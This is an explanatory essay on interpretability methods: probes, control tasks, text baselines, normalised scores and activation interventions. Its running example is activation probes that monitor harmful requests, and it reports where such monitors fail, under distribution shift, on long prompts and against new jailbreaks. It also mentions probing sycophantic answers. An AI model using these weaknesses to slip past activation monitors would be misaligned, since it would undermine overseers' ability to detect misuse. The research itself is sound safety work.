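# Reliable Evidence About a Neural Network's Internal Computations, and Whether It Holds When Conditions Change

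## What does it mean to say that a network represents or computes something?

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as the next word of an answer. Its behavior depends on its weights, which in a large language model are billions of numbers that a training procedure adjusts step by step. Developers design this procedure but not the mechanisms it produces, and in almost all cases they do not understand those mechanisms (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*). Interpretability researchers try to find out what the mechanisms are. They record the numbers that a network computes between input and output, and use them to argue that the network represents some fact, relies on it, or follows some method. These verbs are imprecise, and evidence for a weak claim is easily mistaken for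 evidence for a strong one.

### Activations and the tools for studying them

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. These lists then go through a stack of layers. Each layer contains an attention module, which moves information from one token position to another, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the numbers at each position separately. An activation is the list of numbers the network computes at one layer and one position for a given input.

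The layers add their outputs to a running sum, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the residual stream. Write h₀ for a token's initial list, and a and m for what each layer's attention module and MLP add. After three layers the residual stream at that position holds

h₃ = h₀ + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + (a₃ + m₃)

and so on up the stack. Later layers take their input from this sum, so it is the usual place to record activations. In Meta's Llama-3.1-8B it is 4,096 numbers wide, and a question of twenty tokens yields 81,920 numbers at a single layer.

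A company that offers a language model to the public would like to know when a user asks for help with something harmful. Checking the model's activations is less expensive than having a second language model check every request, because the activations already exist. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers on the activations of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to flag requests for help with cyberattacks, and Google drew on their findings when it deployed such classifiers. A newer design, described in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026), outputs a harm score at every token.

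A small classifier of this kind is called a probe. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) studies a very simple one. It averages the residual stream over the last eight tokens of the prompt, multiplies each number in the average by a learned coefficient, and adds up the results and an offset. If the total exceeds a threshold, the probe classifies the prompt as harmful.

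An intervention is a change made to the activations during a run to see how the output changes. Activation patching, a common form, replaces activations in one run (for example, on "How can I kill a Python process?") with those from another ("How can I kill a person?").

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train, without labels, to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. People or language models then look at the texts on which a direction is active and name it, for example, "requests about weapons".

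### How to score a probe

Suppose a probe gives three harmful prompts scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four harmless ones 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The AUC is the chance that a random harmful prompt scores above a random harmless one. The harmful prompt scores higher in eleven of the twelve possible pairs (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUC is 11/12, or 0.92. Guessing would give 0.5. Acting on the scores also requires a threshold. At 0.5, the probe flags one of the four harmless prompts, a false-positive rate of 25%, and two of the three harmful ones, a true-positive rate of 67%. Halving all seven scores would leave the AUC at 0.92, because the ranking would be the same, but the probe would no longer flag any prompts at that threshold.

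The usual score for a property that comes in degrees is R², the share of the variation that the predictions account for. If four requests have severities of 2, 4, 6 and 8, their squared distances from the average of 5 add up to 20. Predictions of 3, 4, 6 and 7 have squared errors that add up to 2, so R² = 1 − 2/20 = 0.9. A probe that always predicted 5 would score zero, and a less accurate one would score below zero. For sparse autoencoders, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recommends reporting the "unexplained variance", which is 1 − R².

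Each of these numbers applies to a particular population of inputs. The training distribution is the population on which researchers fitted the method. For Tsatsos it was XSTest, a public set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts in which alarming words occur in both the safe and the unsafe prompts. A distribution shift is a difference between that population and the one on which the method is used. When Tsatsos set the threshold to catch 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts, the probes caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench, another public collection. False-positive rates also depend on the inputs. At their default threshold, the same probes flagged at most 3% of ordinary instructions, but 29% to 42% of harmless OR-Bench prompts that sound dangerous.

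### Why full access does not settle the matter

Anyone who has a network's weights can record every activation exactly, repeat the run, and change one number at a time. Sharkey and colleagues remark that nothing comparable is possible with biological systems. But no one can look up what a given number in the recording represents. In the simplified transformers that Elhage and colleagues analyse, one can rotate the whole space of the residual stream, rotate the matrices that interact with it to match, and leave the network's behaviour unchanged. A quarter turn in two dimensions, for example, changes (3, 1) into (−1, 3). Two networks could therefore give identical answers to every question even though their recorded activations looked nothing alike.

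A probe can find a direction along which harmful requests score high. To interpret that direction, it helps to use a distinction from philosophy that *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) applies to neural networks. The vehicle of a representation is the pattern inside the system, and the content is whatever the pattern stands for outside it. We can measure the vehicle exactly, but the content might be "this request would do harm", "this request contains alarming words", or "a well-behaved assistant would refuse this". On most everyday prompts these three agree, so high scores there don't show which one the direction represents.

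More precise recording cannot show which candidate content is right. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) gives the analogy of two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. Looking at them, weighing them and picking them up reveal no difference, but a magnet does. For the harm direction, the equivalent of the magnet would be a set of prompts on which the candidate contents differ, or an intervention whose result depends on which of them is right.

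### One proposed definition

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, try to pin the idea of representation down with a map from activations to the world. Let w be a state of the world, α the process that turns it into an input, and f the part of the network up to the layer under study. Let φ be a simplified description of the world. The network contains a "world model" if there is a simple function g such that

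g(f(α(w))) ≈ φ(w)

for the states w in question. In the harmful-request case, w is a situation in which somebody wants something, α is the typing of the request, φ is a person's judgement of whether the request is harmful, and g is the probe. The equation then asks that two routes to a verdict agree, one through human judgement and one through text, activations and probe. Both φ and g have to be simple. A sufficiently complicated g could do all the work itself, and its success would tell us little about the network.

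Requiring simplicity alone still allows trivial cases, so Li and colleagues add conditions. A world model is "learned" only if no equally simple function can compute the same result directly from the input. On XSTest, the best classifier using only the prompt text reached an AUC of 0.728, while Tsatsos's probes on four models reached 0.878 to 0.931, which is some evidence that this condition holds on XSTest. A world model is "emergent" only if no simple function can recover it from the output. A harm representation in a chat model trained to refuse harmful requests would probably fail this condition, because a simple function could recover the harm judgment from whether the model refuses.

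A world model is "causal" if some aspect of the output depends on it. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a neuron that Alec Radford and colleagues found in 2017 in a network trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. The neuron's value tracked the reviewer's mood, and when Radford and colleagues fixed it at zero or one, the network's text turned negative or positive, respectively. A "local" world model holds only for some states of the world. Li and colleagues suspect that this is the best available for general-purpose systems.

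Other researchers use different definitions. Joshi and colleagues call any subspace of the activation space a "feature", whether or not it means anything. Barez and colleagues reserve the word for a structure that both predicts a concept and is causally relevant to it. The claim that a network has a harmfulness feature therefore needs little evidence under the first definition, but under the second it requires an experiment that Tsatsos, for example, did not run.

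### Four claims of rising strength

It is safer to leave "represents" aside and state which of four things one is asserting.

The most modest is that the property is decodable: some probe of a stated kind can predict it from the activations. For our example this means that a linear probe separates harmful from harmless requests it has not seen before. An AUC near 0.5 on such requests would refute the claim for linear probes at that layer, though a more flexible probe might still succeed. According to Joshi and colleagues, evidence of this sort licenses the statement that refusal, say, is decodable from a layer, and does not license the statement that the layer computes refusal. (A high score also has pitfalls of its own, beginning with what the words of the prompt already give away.)

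A stronger claim is that the network uses the information, meaning that changing the information would change the output. If a chat model uses information about whether a request is harmful, shifting its activations along the probe's direction should make it refuse a harmless request, and shifting them the opposite way should make it comply with a harmful one. A change in the output is not enough to show this, because almost any large enough disturbance to the activations would cause one.

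Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, shows how misleading this can be. The study planted a hint naming a wrong option in multiple-choice questions and tested whether models drew on the hint again when they later explained their answers. In one model, a direction predicted the hint with an R² of 0.95, and editing the activations along it had a clear effect, larger than editing along a random direction. But a direction fitted the same way to scrambled labels produced 61% to 76% of that effect.

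The corresponding test for the harm probe would be to fit a direction to shuffled "harmful" and "harmless" labels and make edits of the same size along it. If refusals shift about as much, the original edits are no longer evidence that the network uses the information the probe found. As Eftekharizadeh argues, use is then "not established", which is weaker than refuted, because the network may carry the same information in a direction nobody tested. Refuting the claim would require ruling out every such direction, which is rarely feasible.

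A still more ambitious claim is that the network uses the information in a specific algorithm. The standard successful example is a small transformer trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, where 9 + 5 = 2. A person might solve such sums with simple carries. Sharkey and colleagues recount that the network had learned a strategy based on the Fourier transform, a way of breaking signals into waves, and that researchers understood this strategy only in retrospect.

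Suppose someone proposes that the network handles harmful requests by identifying the action a request names, then the action's target, and combining the two into a verdict that later layers turn into a refusal. This proposal makes risky predictions, such as that the model will refuse if we patch the activations for the target ("a person") into the run on the Python question. If the model still explains how to end a process, that is evidence against the proposal. A refusal would fit the proposal, but it might also fit a different algorithm.

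The last claim is that the finding still holds under other conditions. This claim can be added to any of the others, and each needs its own test, because a property may remain decodable in new conditions after the network has stopped using it. For the harm probe, the claim could be that a probe fitted to short prompts also works on long ones, which a labelled set of long prompts would be enough to refute. Kramár and colleagues found that existing probe designs do fail when prompts get longer. Interventions can fail in new conditions too. An edit that makes a model refuse the tested prompts may not work against a new jailbreak, a prompt written to get around a model's refusals.

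Published work often blurs these levels. Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that about half could be read as asserting more than the method had shown. The count depends on how readers interpret verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which some authors may use loosely, so it measures ambiguity more than error. Whether any of the four claims must rest on evidence that nobody could doubt is a separate dispute.

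### Three things that can change

"Other conditions" covers three kinds of change. The inputs may differ from the training distribution. The model may run differently, for example with its weights rounded to fewer bits to save memory, or without the formatting that normally marks a user's turn in a chat. Or the developer may change the weights by training the model further.

Tsatsos's study includes all three kinds of change. Tsatsos fitted the probes on XSTest and also tested them on OR-Bench. The two largest models ran with 4-bit instead of 16-bit weights, and the chat models received raw text outside their usual format. Tsatsos also fitted each probe to a base model, then applied it unchanged to a chat version of that model and to a version trained further on the output of a stronger reasoning model.

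In the successors, the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the tool still worked on XSTest, where its AUC changed by no more than 0.027. On the base models, whose weights had not changed, the AUC fell to between 0.669 and 0.840 when OR-Bench prompts replaced those of XSTest.

We can't tell from a drop in a probe's score alone whether the activations have lost the information or the old probe can no longer detect it. Training a new probe under the new conditions helps distinguish these cases. If the new probe does well, the information is still there and the old probe has failed. If it also does badly, the network may no longer carry the information in a form this kind of probe can detect, or the new inputs may never have produced it.

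## What does a successful probe show?

A probe that predicts a property of new inputs shows that the property is decodable, the weakest of the four claims. Even this can mean very little, because a probe can easily get a high score in several ways.

### Fitting and scoring a linear probe

In 2024 the researchers Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark reported that linear probes could read the locations of places from the activations of Llama-2, a family of language models from Meta. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, probed the smallest of these models again with their list of 39,585 places, and the procedure is typical. Barenholtz gave the model each name by itself and recorded the residual stream at the name's last token, which is a list of 4,096 numbers, h₁ to h₄₀₉₆. The probe predicts the latitude as

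ŷ = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₄₀₉₆h₄₀₉₆ + b

Fitting the probe means finding the coefficients w and the offset b that make

Σ (y − ŷ)² + α Σ w²

as small as possible, where y is the true latitude and the first sum runs over the training places. The second term penalises large coefficients. Without it, a probe with thousands of coefficients can pick up accidental patterns in the training list that don't hold anywhere else. To set α, Barenholtz tried 29 values and kept the one that worked best when the probe had to predict training places left out of the fit. Longitude gets its own coefficients. For a property that comes in categories, such as noun or verb, the probe computes one weighted sum per category, and the softmax function turns these sums into probabilities that add up to one.

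The score comes from places that were not used to fit the probe. They should not be used to choose the layer either, because if a researcher tries every layer and reports the best test result, that result will be partly luck. For this reason, *Why2Speak* (2026), a study of models that decide whether to intervene, selects its layers using only training data.

Gurnee and Tegmark's probes reached an R² of 0.88 on world places with the smallest Llama-2 model and 0.91 with the largest. To judge these scores, we need to know how well one could do without the network.

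### A flexible probe can learn the task itself

A probe can be a small neural network instead of a linear model, but then it may compute a property itself rather than read it from the large network's activations. Researchers first raised this concern about probes for grammar. Suppose a probe labels each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb and so on. If the activations only identify the word, a flexible probe can memorise that "dog" is a noun and score well, even though the activations contain no grammatical information.

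Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed measuring how much a probe can memorise. For each distinct word they drew one of 45 labels at random and attached it to every occurrence of that word, so that "dog" might always count as a preposition. The only way to do well on this control task is to identify the word and remember its label. They then defined

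selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

On the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018, a linear probe labelled 97.2% of words correctly and scored 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% on the real task and 92.8% on the control task, a selectivity of only 4.5. Its extra tenth of a point on the real task may therefore come from its greater capacity to memorize. A linear probe on ELMo's second layer was slightly less accurate (96.6%) than one on the first but more selective (31.4), which suggests that probes on the first layer rely more on the identity of the word.

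Selectivity has critics. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, pointed out that the ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table, so maximising selectivity favours probes that are bad at memorising, even though knowing a language involves a good deal of memory. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a different kind of probe that reached 74.48% on random labels. That score would make it the least selective probe in the study, but the study's other tests pointed the opposite way. The paper's explanation is that the representation may still help the probe fit random labels, so the control score cannot be attributed entirely to the probe.

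Control tasks are still used, and they work best when they target a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching in a state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. The control shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, so that position is the only clue left. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat their controls, with an average AUC gain of 0.284 on one model and 0.263 on the other.

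Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measured effort instead of accuracy. Imagine that Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. She sends a first batch of t₁ labels uncompressed, at log₂ K bits each if there are K possible labels. Both of them then fit the same probe to what Bob has received, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next batch. A label to which the probe gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits. They refit the probe on everything sent so far and continue, so the total is

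L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(label | activation)

With 45 possible labels, sending one uncompressed takes 5.5 bits, while sending one that the probe predicted with 90% confidence takes 0.15. If the pattern is easy to find in the activations, the probe learns it early and the total number of bits stays small. On ELMo's first layer, a probe with two hidden layers scored 97.5% on real parts of speech and 91.9% on random labels. That difference is modest, but sending the real labels took 96 kilobits and the random ones took 515. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes the same method for its own probes.

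### The input may give the answer away

These remedies deal with the probe, but they don't help when the answer can be read directly from the input text. If unsafe prompts tend to contain the word "bomb", a probe will identify them very accurately even in a network that passes on its input unchanged.

The usual check is to fit a classifier to the text alone. For the harm probes, Tsatsos turned each prompt into a list of word counts, giving less weight to words that occur in most prompts, and fitted the same kind of classifier to the counts as to the activations. Counts of short letter sequences worked best. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) requires a probe to beat both a text classifier and always guessing the most common label before it counts as evidence of information inside the model.

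The margin between probes and text classifiers varies a lot by topic. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), probes on Google's Gemma-3-12B separated sycophantic answers, which tell users what they want to hear, from other answers. A word-count classifier came within 0.01 to 0.03 AUC of the probes, so most of their performance is achievable without access to the model. The margin was larger for sentiment in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), where word counts reached an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.97 for activations. Counting words does not reveal that "not bad" is praise. The margin can also change during a single run. *Why2Speak* found that probes for the model's eventual decision beat the text classifier only modestly before the model had reasoned, and substantially afterwards. An early probe's success might have looked like evidence that the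 model had already decided, even though much of what the probe detected was in the prompt.

### No representation holds more information than its input

A more radical objection comes from information theory. The mutual information I(T; h) between a target T and an activation h is the number of bits by which knowing h reduces our uncertainty about T. The network computes h from its input x and from nothing else that varies between inputs. The data-processing inequality then gives

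I(T; h) ≤ I(T; x)

because processing can lose information about T but cannot add any. Pimentel and colleagues went further. If a network never gives two different sentences the same activations, one could in principle recover the sentence from them, and the two sides are equal. Asking whether the activations of BERT, Google's 2018 language model, contain information about grammar is then the same as asking whether the sentence does, and we know the answer without running a probe.

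They concluded that researchers should use the most accurate probe available, because on this view learning the task and finding the information are the same thing. Their experiments also showed that BERT added little to a simple alternative. In English, uncertainty about a word's part of speech starts at 3.61 bits. A fixed vector for the word, identical in every sentence, cuts it to 0.39 bits, and BERT's activation cuts it to 0.23. In six of the eleven languages, BERT did no better than the fixed vectors. In theory it cannot do worse, since its activations also identify the word, but it did worse in practice because real probes learn from limited data, so information that is present may still be hard to extract.

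Pimentel and colleagues called for a rigorous account of this "ease of extraction". Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) took up this idea in *Conditional probing*, using the example of an encrypted document, which contains as much information about its topic as the readable version but is useless to anyone without the key. In their view, a network does useful work when it makes information accessible, so they measure only what a stated family of probes, such as linear ones, can extract. The choice of family becomes part of the hypothesis. Researchers still don't agree on which family to use, so *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026) reports results for both linear and more flexible probes.

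Hewitt and colleagues also improved the comparison with a baseline B, such as the fixed word vectors. The simple method is to score one probe on h and another on B, and subtract. Consider a layer that stores the part of speech only of ambiguous words like "love". It would lose to the word vectors, because most words are not ambiguous, even though it holds exactly what they lack. Conditional probing gives both probes the baseline:

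gain = score(B and h together) − score(B alone)

In RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, the simple method suggested that information about parts of speech fades in the later layers. With conditional probing, only the information already available from the word itself faded, while the information that depends on context lasted much deeper into the network.

### Floor, ceiling and headroom

A gain of 0.2 in a probe's score could be nearly all of the possible improvement or a small part of it. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021), a study of place names, divided a probe's error by its error on shuffled targets. This compares the score with a baseline, but not with the best score the input allows. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, provides both reference points.

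The researcher first names three things: the target T, the full input I that the network receives, and some restricted information O, the simple inputs whose contribution should not count. Let Var(T) be the variance of the target, and let E[Var(T | O)] be the average variance that remains once we know O. Then

floor = 1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T)

ceiling = 1 − E[Var(T | I)] / Var(T)

These are the best R² that anyone could get from the simple inputs and from the full input. The difference between them is the headroom, and the normalised score is the share of it that the probe recovers:

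U = (probe R² − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The ceiling restates the data-processing inequality in terms of R². Since the activations come from I, no probe on them can predict better than the best predictor from I. A probe can score below the floor, in which case its score is no evidence of anything beyond O.

Calculating either quantity exactly requires knowing how the data were generated. When this is unknown, Garg estimates the quantities by fitting a fixed set of linear and non-linear predictors to O and to I, picking the best predictor on one part of the data, and scoring it on another. The estimates were close to the true values in two simulations where those values were known.

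A change in the data alone can eliminate headroom in two ways. The target may stop depending on the hidden quantity that the network has to infer, so the simple inputs are enough to predict the target and the floor rises to the ceiling. Or the input may stop carrying information about that quantity, which lowers the ceiling to the floor.

Garg's best worked example is scGPT, a model trained on measurements of gene activity in single cells. A sequencing machine counts the RNA molecules it finds for each gene in each cell. The counts differ between cells partly because the machine reads some cells more thoroughly (at greater "depth") and partly because the cells really differ. The target is how precisely the counts, taken together, pin down a gene's activity:

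T = log Σ 1 / (1/d + b)

where the sum runs over cells, d is the depth for that gene and cell, and b is the gene's biological variability. Depth alone goes some way towards predicting T, so it serves as O. The full input adds the counts, from which one can infer b. Nobody knows the true b for real cells, so Garg estimated it from a random half of the cells and used the other half for the model, the floor and the ceiling. Otherwise the ceiling could have been high merely because its predictor was recomputing its own target.

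On a dataset of about 10,000 human blood cells, the probe reached an R² of 0.81. The floor was 0.60 and the ceiling 0.97, so U = 0.21/0.37, or 57%. On another dataset, of about 20,000 cells from several donors, the probe reached only 0.57, but the floor was 0.13 and the ceiling again 0.97, so U = 0.44/0.84, or 52%. scGPT therefore recovers about the same share of the recoverable information in both datasets, and most of the gap between the raw scores comes from how much can be predicted from depth. On lung and breast tissue, it recovered 47% and 28%.

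### Four published claims re-examined

Garg then computed floors for four well-known studies of language models. This requires only the inputs, the labels and the split into training and test sets, not the models. The simple inputs, O, are counts of words or short letter sequences in the text, except in the study of the board game Othello, where they are summaries of the moves. Garg used accuracy instead of R² when the labels were categories, and set the ceiling at 1 in all four cases.

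| Target | Floor | Probe | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates, world places | 0.61 | 0.88 to 0.91 | 0.70 to 0.77 |
| Coordinates, US places | 0.46 | 0.80 to 0.86 | 0.63 to 0.75 |
| Coordinates, New York City | 0.33 | 0.22 to 0.36 | −0.17 to 0.04 |
| Othello, black/white/empty, linear probe | 0.80 | 0.74 | −0.30 |
| Othello, black/white/empty, non-linear probe | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| Othello, mine/theirs/empty, linear probe | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
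| Truth, from number comparisons to translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Truth, from cities to negated translations | 0.50 | 0.96 to 0.99 | 0.92 to 0.98 |
| User's age, gender, education and status | 0.92 to 0.98 | 0.94 to 0.98 | headroom too small |

**Places.** The spelling of a place's name predicts its location surprisingly well. Some of the strings in Gurnee and Tegmark's data include the state ("Iowa's Dallas County"), and letter patterns hint at the local language. The probes still recover most of the remaining headroom for the world and for the United States, so they can read a good deal about location from Llama-2's activations that a classifier cannot learn from the names. For New York City, however, the smaller model's score is below the floor and the larger model's is within the floor's margin of error, so borough names and street numbers could account for both scores.

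The surviving result may still not amount to a map. Barenholtz compares it with a more demanding baseline, static word vectors, which summarise the other words that a word tends to appear with. Averaging the vectors of the words in a name gives an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates, no better than spelling. But vectors for whole Wikipedia entries, one for each place or person, match Pythia-2.8B, an open language model, on coordinates and Llama-2-7B on the year in which historical figures died. The language models beat averaged word vectors mostly by getting the country or century right. Within a country or century, every method orders the items poorly, although one would expect a map or timeline to provide that order.

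This baseline gets some help because somebody has already matched each name to the right Wikipedia entry, whereas Llama-2 has to identify the place from the name alone. I would not call the entry vectors a "simple input" in the same sense as spelling, but they are a good reason to describe the finding as information about location rather than as a "map".

**The Othello board.** In Othello, a player who places a disc flips any of the opponent's discs in a line between it and another of the player's own. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer on lists of moves and reported in 2022 that probes could recover the board from its activations. The moves determine the board, so the accuracy ceiling is exactly 100%. Garg's floor is the accuracy of predictions based on who placed each disc and how long ago, ignoring flips. This floor is 80%, which is higher than the accuracy of the linear probe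 that classifies squares as black, white or empty. A non-linear probe recovers 45% of the headroom between the floor and the ceiling.

In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues labelled the same squares relative to the player about to move, as "mine", "theirs" or "empty". With these labels, a linear probe is right 99% of the time and recovers 92% of the headroom. The claim that the network tracks the effect of flips in a linearly readable form therefore still holds, but only when the squares are labelled the way the network represents them.

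The first linear probe falls below the floor even when both are limited to linear predictors. The floor, which could previously use non-linear predictors, drops to 0.76, and the probe scores 0.74. The network also hasn't simply discarded the placement information while adding something about flips, because when Garg gave a linear probe the placements and the activations together, its accuracy on black and white squares did not improve. Its accuracy on "mine" and "theirs" improved by 18 percentage points.

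**Truth.** Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark reported in 2023 that true and false statements lie in different directions in a model's activations. Separating them within a single dataset can be trivial. When every statement says that one number is larger than another, a text classifier reaches 99% accuracy without using any general notion of truth. Training on one kind of statement and testing on another is more informative. A text classifier trained on number comparisons performs at chance on Spanish–English translations, while probes of the model's activations reach 97%. This is the strongest of the four results.

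It does not hold for every pair of datasets. The text classifier trained only on "larger than" statements gets every "smaller than" statement wrong, because a big first number now makes the statement false. In the same test, the probes on the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 were right 7% of the time, and those on the 70-billion-parameter model 55%. Since 7% is far below chance, the probes on the smaller model had found something real, but it was probably the order of the numbers. (U is not meaningful when the floor is this far below chance, so Garg compares the raw scores.) In all the successful transfers, the training set included both a type of statement and its opposite, which makes it harder for a probe to rely on this kind of cue.

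**User attributes.** In 2024 Chen and colleagues trained probes on Llama-2-Chat to predict a user's age, gender, education level and socioeconomic status from a conversation. They took the probes' success as a sign that the model internally represents the user. The conversations were written by language models playing users with given attributes. A classifier given only the text identifies those attributes with 92% to 98% accuracy, and every published score for the probes meant to read the attributes is within the margin of error of that baseline. The text classifier partly learns the style of the model that wrote the dialogue, since its accuracy drops to between 76% and 90% when it is trained on conversations by GPT-3.5 and tested on those by Llama-2-Chat.

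This doesn't refute Chen and colleagues, because their data could hardly reveal a model of the user even if the network had one. A better test would need conversations that let a reader infer the attribute without the wording revealing it, and these are much harder to produce.

### What the normalised score depends on

The analyst decides which inputs count as simple, and that choice can reverse the conclusion. When the Othello floor used only the move number and the square's position, it was 0.62, and the linear probe for black and white recovered a third of the headroom. When the floor also used who placed each disc, the share recovered fell to −0.30. Garg also probed a model fine-tuned on chemical data for the energies of electrons in molecules. The choice mattered little there, and U for one of the energies fell only from 0.86 to 0.82 across four increasingly rich floors. Garg recommends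 choosing the target and the simple inputs before looking at any probe scores, and reporting several nested floors when no single one is obvious.

A complete list of the letter sequences in a name almost determines the name, so under the formal definition a text floor would equal the ceiling, leaving no headroom. For the language models, Garg instead measures what a few standard predictors can learn from a limited number of labelled examples, so the floors depend on the number of examples. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, a word-count classifier for toxic text reached an AUC of 0.836 with 500 labelled examples and 0.904 with about 5,000. More labels would probably raise some of Garg's floors too. The remaining headroom mixes information the network computes from the input with information it stored during training.

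The ceiling is often a guess. Predicting a city's location from its name takes knowledge that the probe's training data cannot supply, so Garg could not estimate the ceiling for that task and assumed the highest possible value. If the true ceiling for world places were 0.95, the smaller model's U would rise from 0.70 to 0.79. If a better text classifier then raised the floor to 0.80, U would fall to 0.53. Garg treats these values as approximate because setting the ceiling too high lowers U, while setting the floor too low raises it. U becomes useless when the floor and ceiling are only a few points apart. For education, a probe about one percentage point below the floor scores −0.24.

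The same arithmetic can be applied roughly to Tsatsos's harm probes, using AUC in place of R², the text classifier's 0.728 as the floor and an assumed ceiling of 1. The probes recover between 55% and 75% of the headroom on XSTest. That is a respectable share, but probes on an untrained network might recover some of it too, and the result doesn't show whether the chat model uses this information when it refuses a request.

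## How can one tell whether the network uses the information?

To find out whether a chat model's refusals depend on what a harm probe detects, researchers have to intervene on the activations.

### Four kinds of intervention

Ablation disables a component, such as an attention layer, by replacing its output with zeros, its average output over many prompts, or its output on an unrelated prompt. The rest of the network runs as usual.

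Removing a direction is more selective. Let v be a direction of length one, such as the direction of a linear probe. Multiplying the matching numbers in v and an activation h and adding up the products gives v·h, which measures how far h extends along v. Removal subtracts that part:

h′ = h − (v·h) v

Activation patching can help to locate a fact. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give the example of storing one component's activation from a run on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and inserting it into a run on "The Colosseum is in". If the model now answers "Paris", the component matters for recalling where landmarks are. A researcher can also patch a single direction, by giving run B the component along v from run A:

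h_B′ = h_B + (v·h_A − v·h_B) v

Steering adds a chosen amount α of the direction, h′ = h + αv, and needs no second run.

Suppose a layer held only two numbers, (5, 5) for "How can I kill a person?" and (5, 0) for "How can I kill a Python process?", and the harm direction was v = (0.6, 0.8). The components along v are 7 and 3. Removing v from the harmful request leaves (5, 5) − 7 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6), whose component along v is zero. Patching the harmful request's component into the harmless request gives (5, 0) + 4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (7.4, 3.2), whose component along v is 7. Steering the harmless request with α = 2 gives (5, 0) + 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (6.2, 1.6).

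In this example, the harmless request has a component of 3, so removing the harmful request's component, which sets it to zero, pushes the request well past "harmless" rather than to a neutral point. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all such edits on one scale, on which 1 is the prompt's own value, −1 is the value from the opposite prompt, and 0 is the midpoint. Here the midpoint is 5, and removal lands at −2.5. Ablating with zeros or averages has the same problem, because the strength of the edit depends on the data and varies from prompt to prompt.

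### What each result licenses

If removing the direction v makes the model stop refusing harmful requests, the information along v was necessary for refusal on those prompts. This conclusion needs a control, because Eftekharizadeh's experiment showed that directions fitted to scrambled labels can have much of the same effect.

If patching the component from the harmful run into the harmless run makes the model refuse, that component is sufficient to produce a refusal even when everything else comes from a harmless request. This result doesn't show that refusals normally come about this way.

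Steering alone shows only influence, because the researcher chooses the steering strength α and may choose a value that never occurs in practice. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, cite patching experiments that multiplied a feature's value by up to 15.

Negative results are weaker evidence than positive ones. If removing v changes nothing, the network may carry the same information in another direction, and if patching changes nothing, a refusal may depend on several components at once. Even when removal and patching both have the expected effect, they don't establish which algorithm the network uses, because incompatible explanations can pass the same causal tests.

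### When other components compensate

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, used two measures of each layer's importance in a language model with 7 billion parameters, which they gave factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". The direct effect is how much a layer's own output, once added to the residual stream, raises the score of the model's top answer. The total effect is how much that score falls when they ablate the layer by replacing its output with outputs from 15 other prompts.

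For most layers and prompts, the total effect of ablating a layer was smaller than the layer's direct effect on the answer. One would expect it to be at least as large, because an ablation also disrupts any later layer that depends on the missing output. But later layers partly compensated for the loss. When McGrath and colleagues ablated attention layer 18 on one prompt, for example, layer 20 contributed more to the answer than it had before, and some later MLPs that had been lowering the answer's score lowered it less. This compensation is called the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads when someone cut one off.

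Suppose a component adds 5 to the score of the right answer, and a later component responds by subtracting 2. Ablating the first component removes both effects, so the score drops by only 3. Ablation then understates the first component's contribution, and if the later component cancelled that contribution completely, ablation would make the first component look unused.

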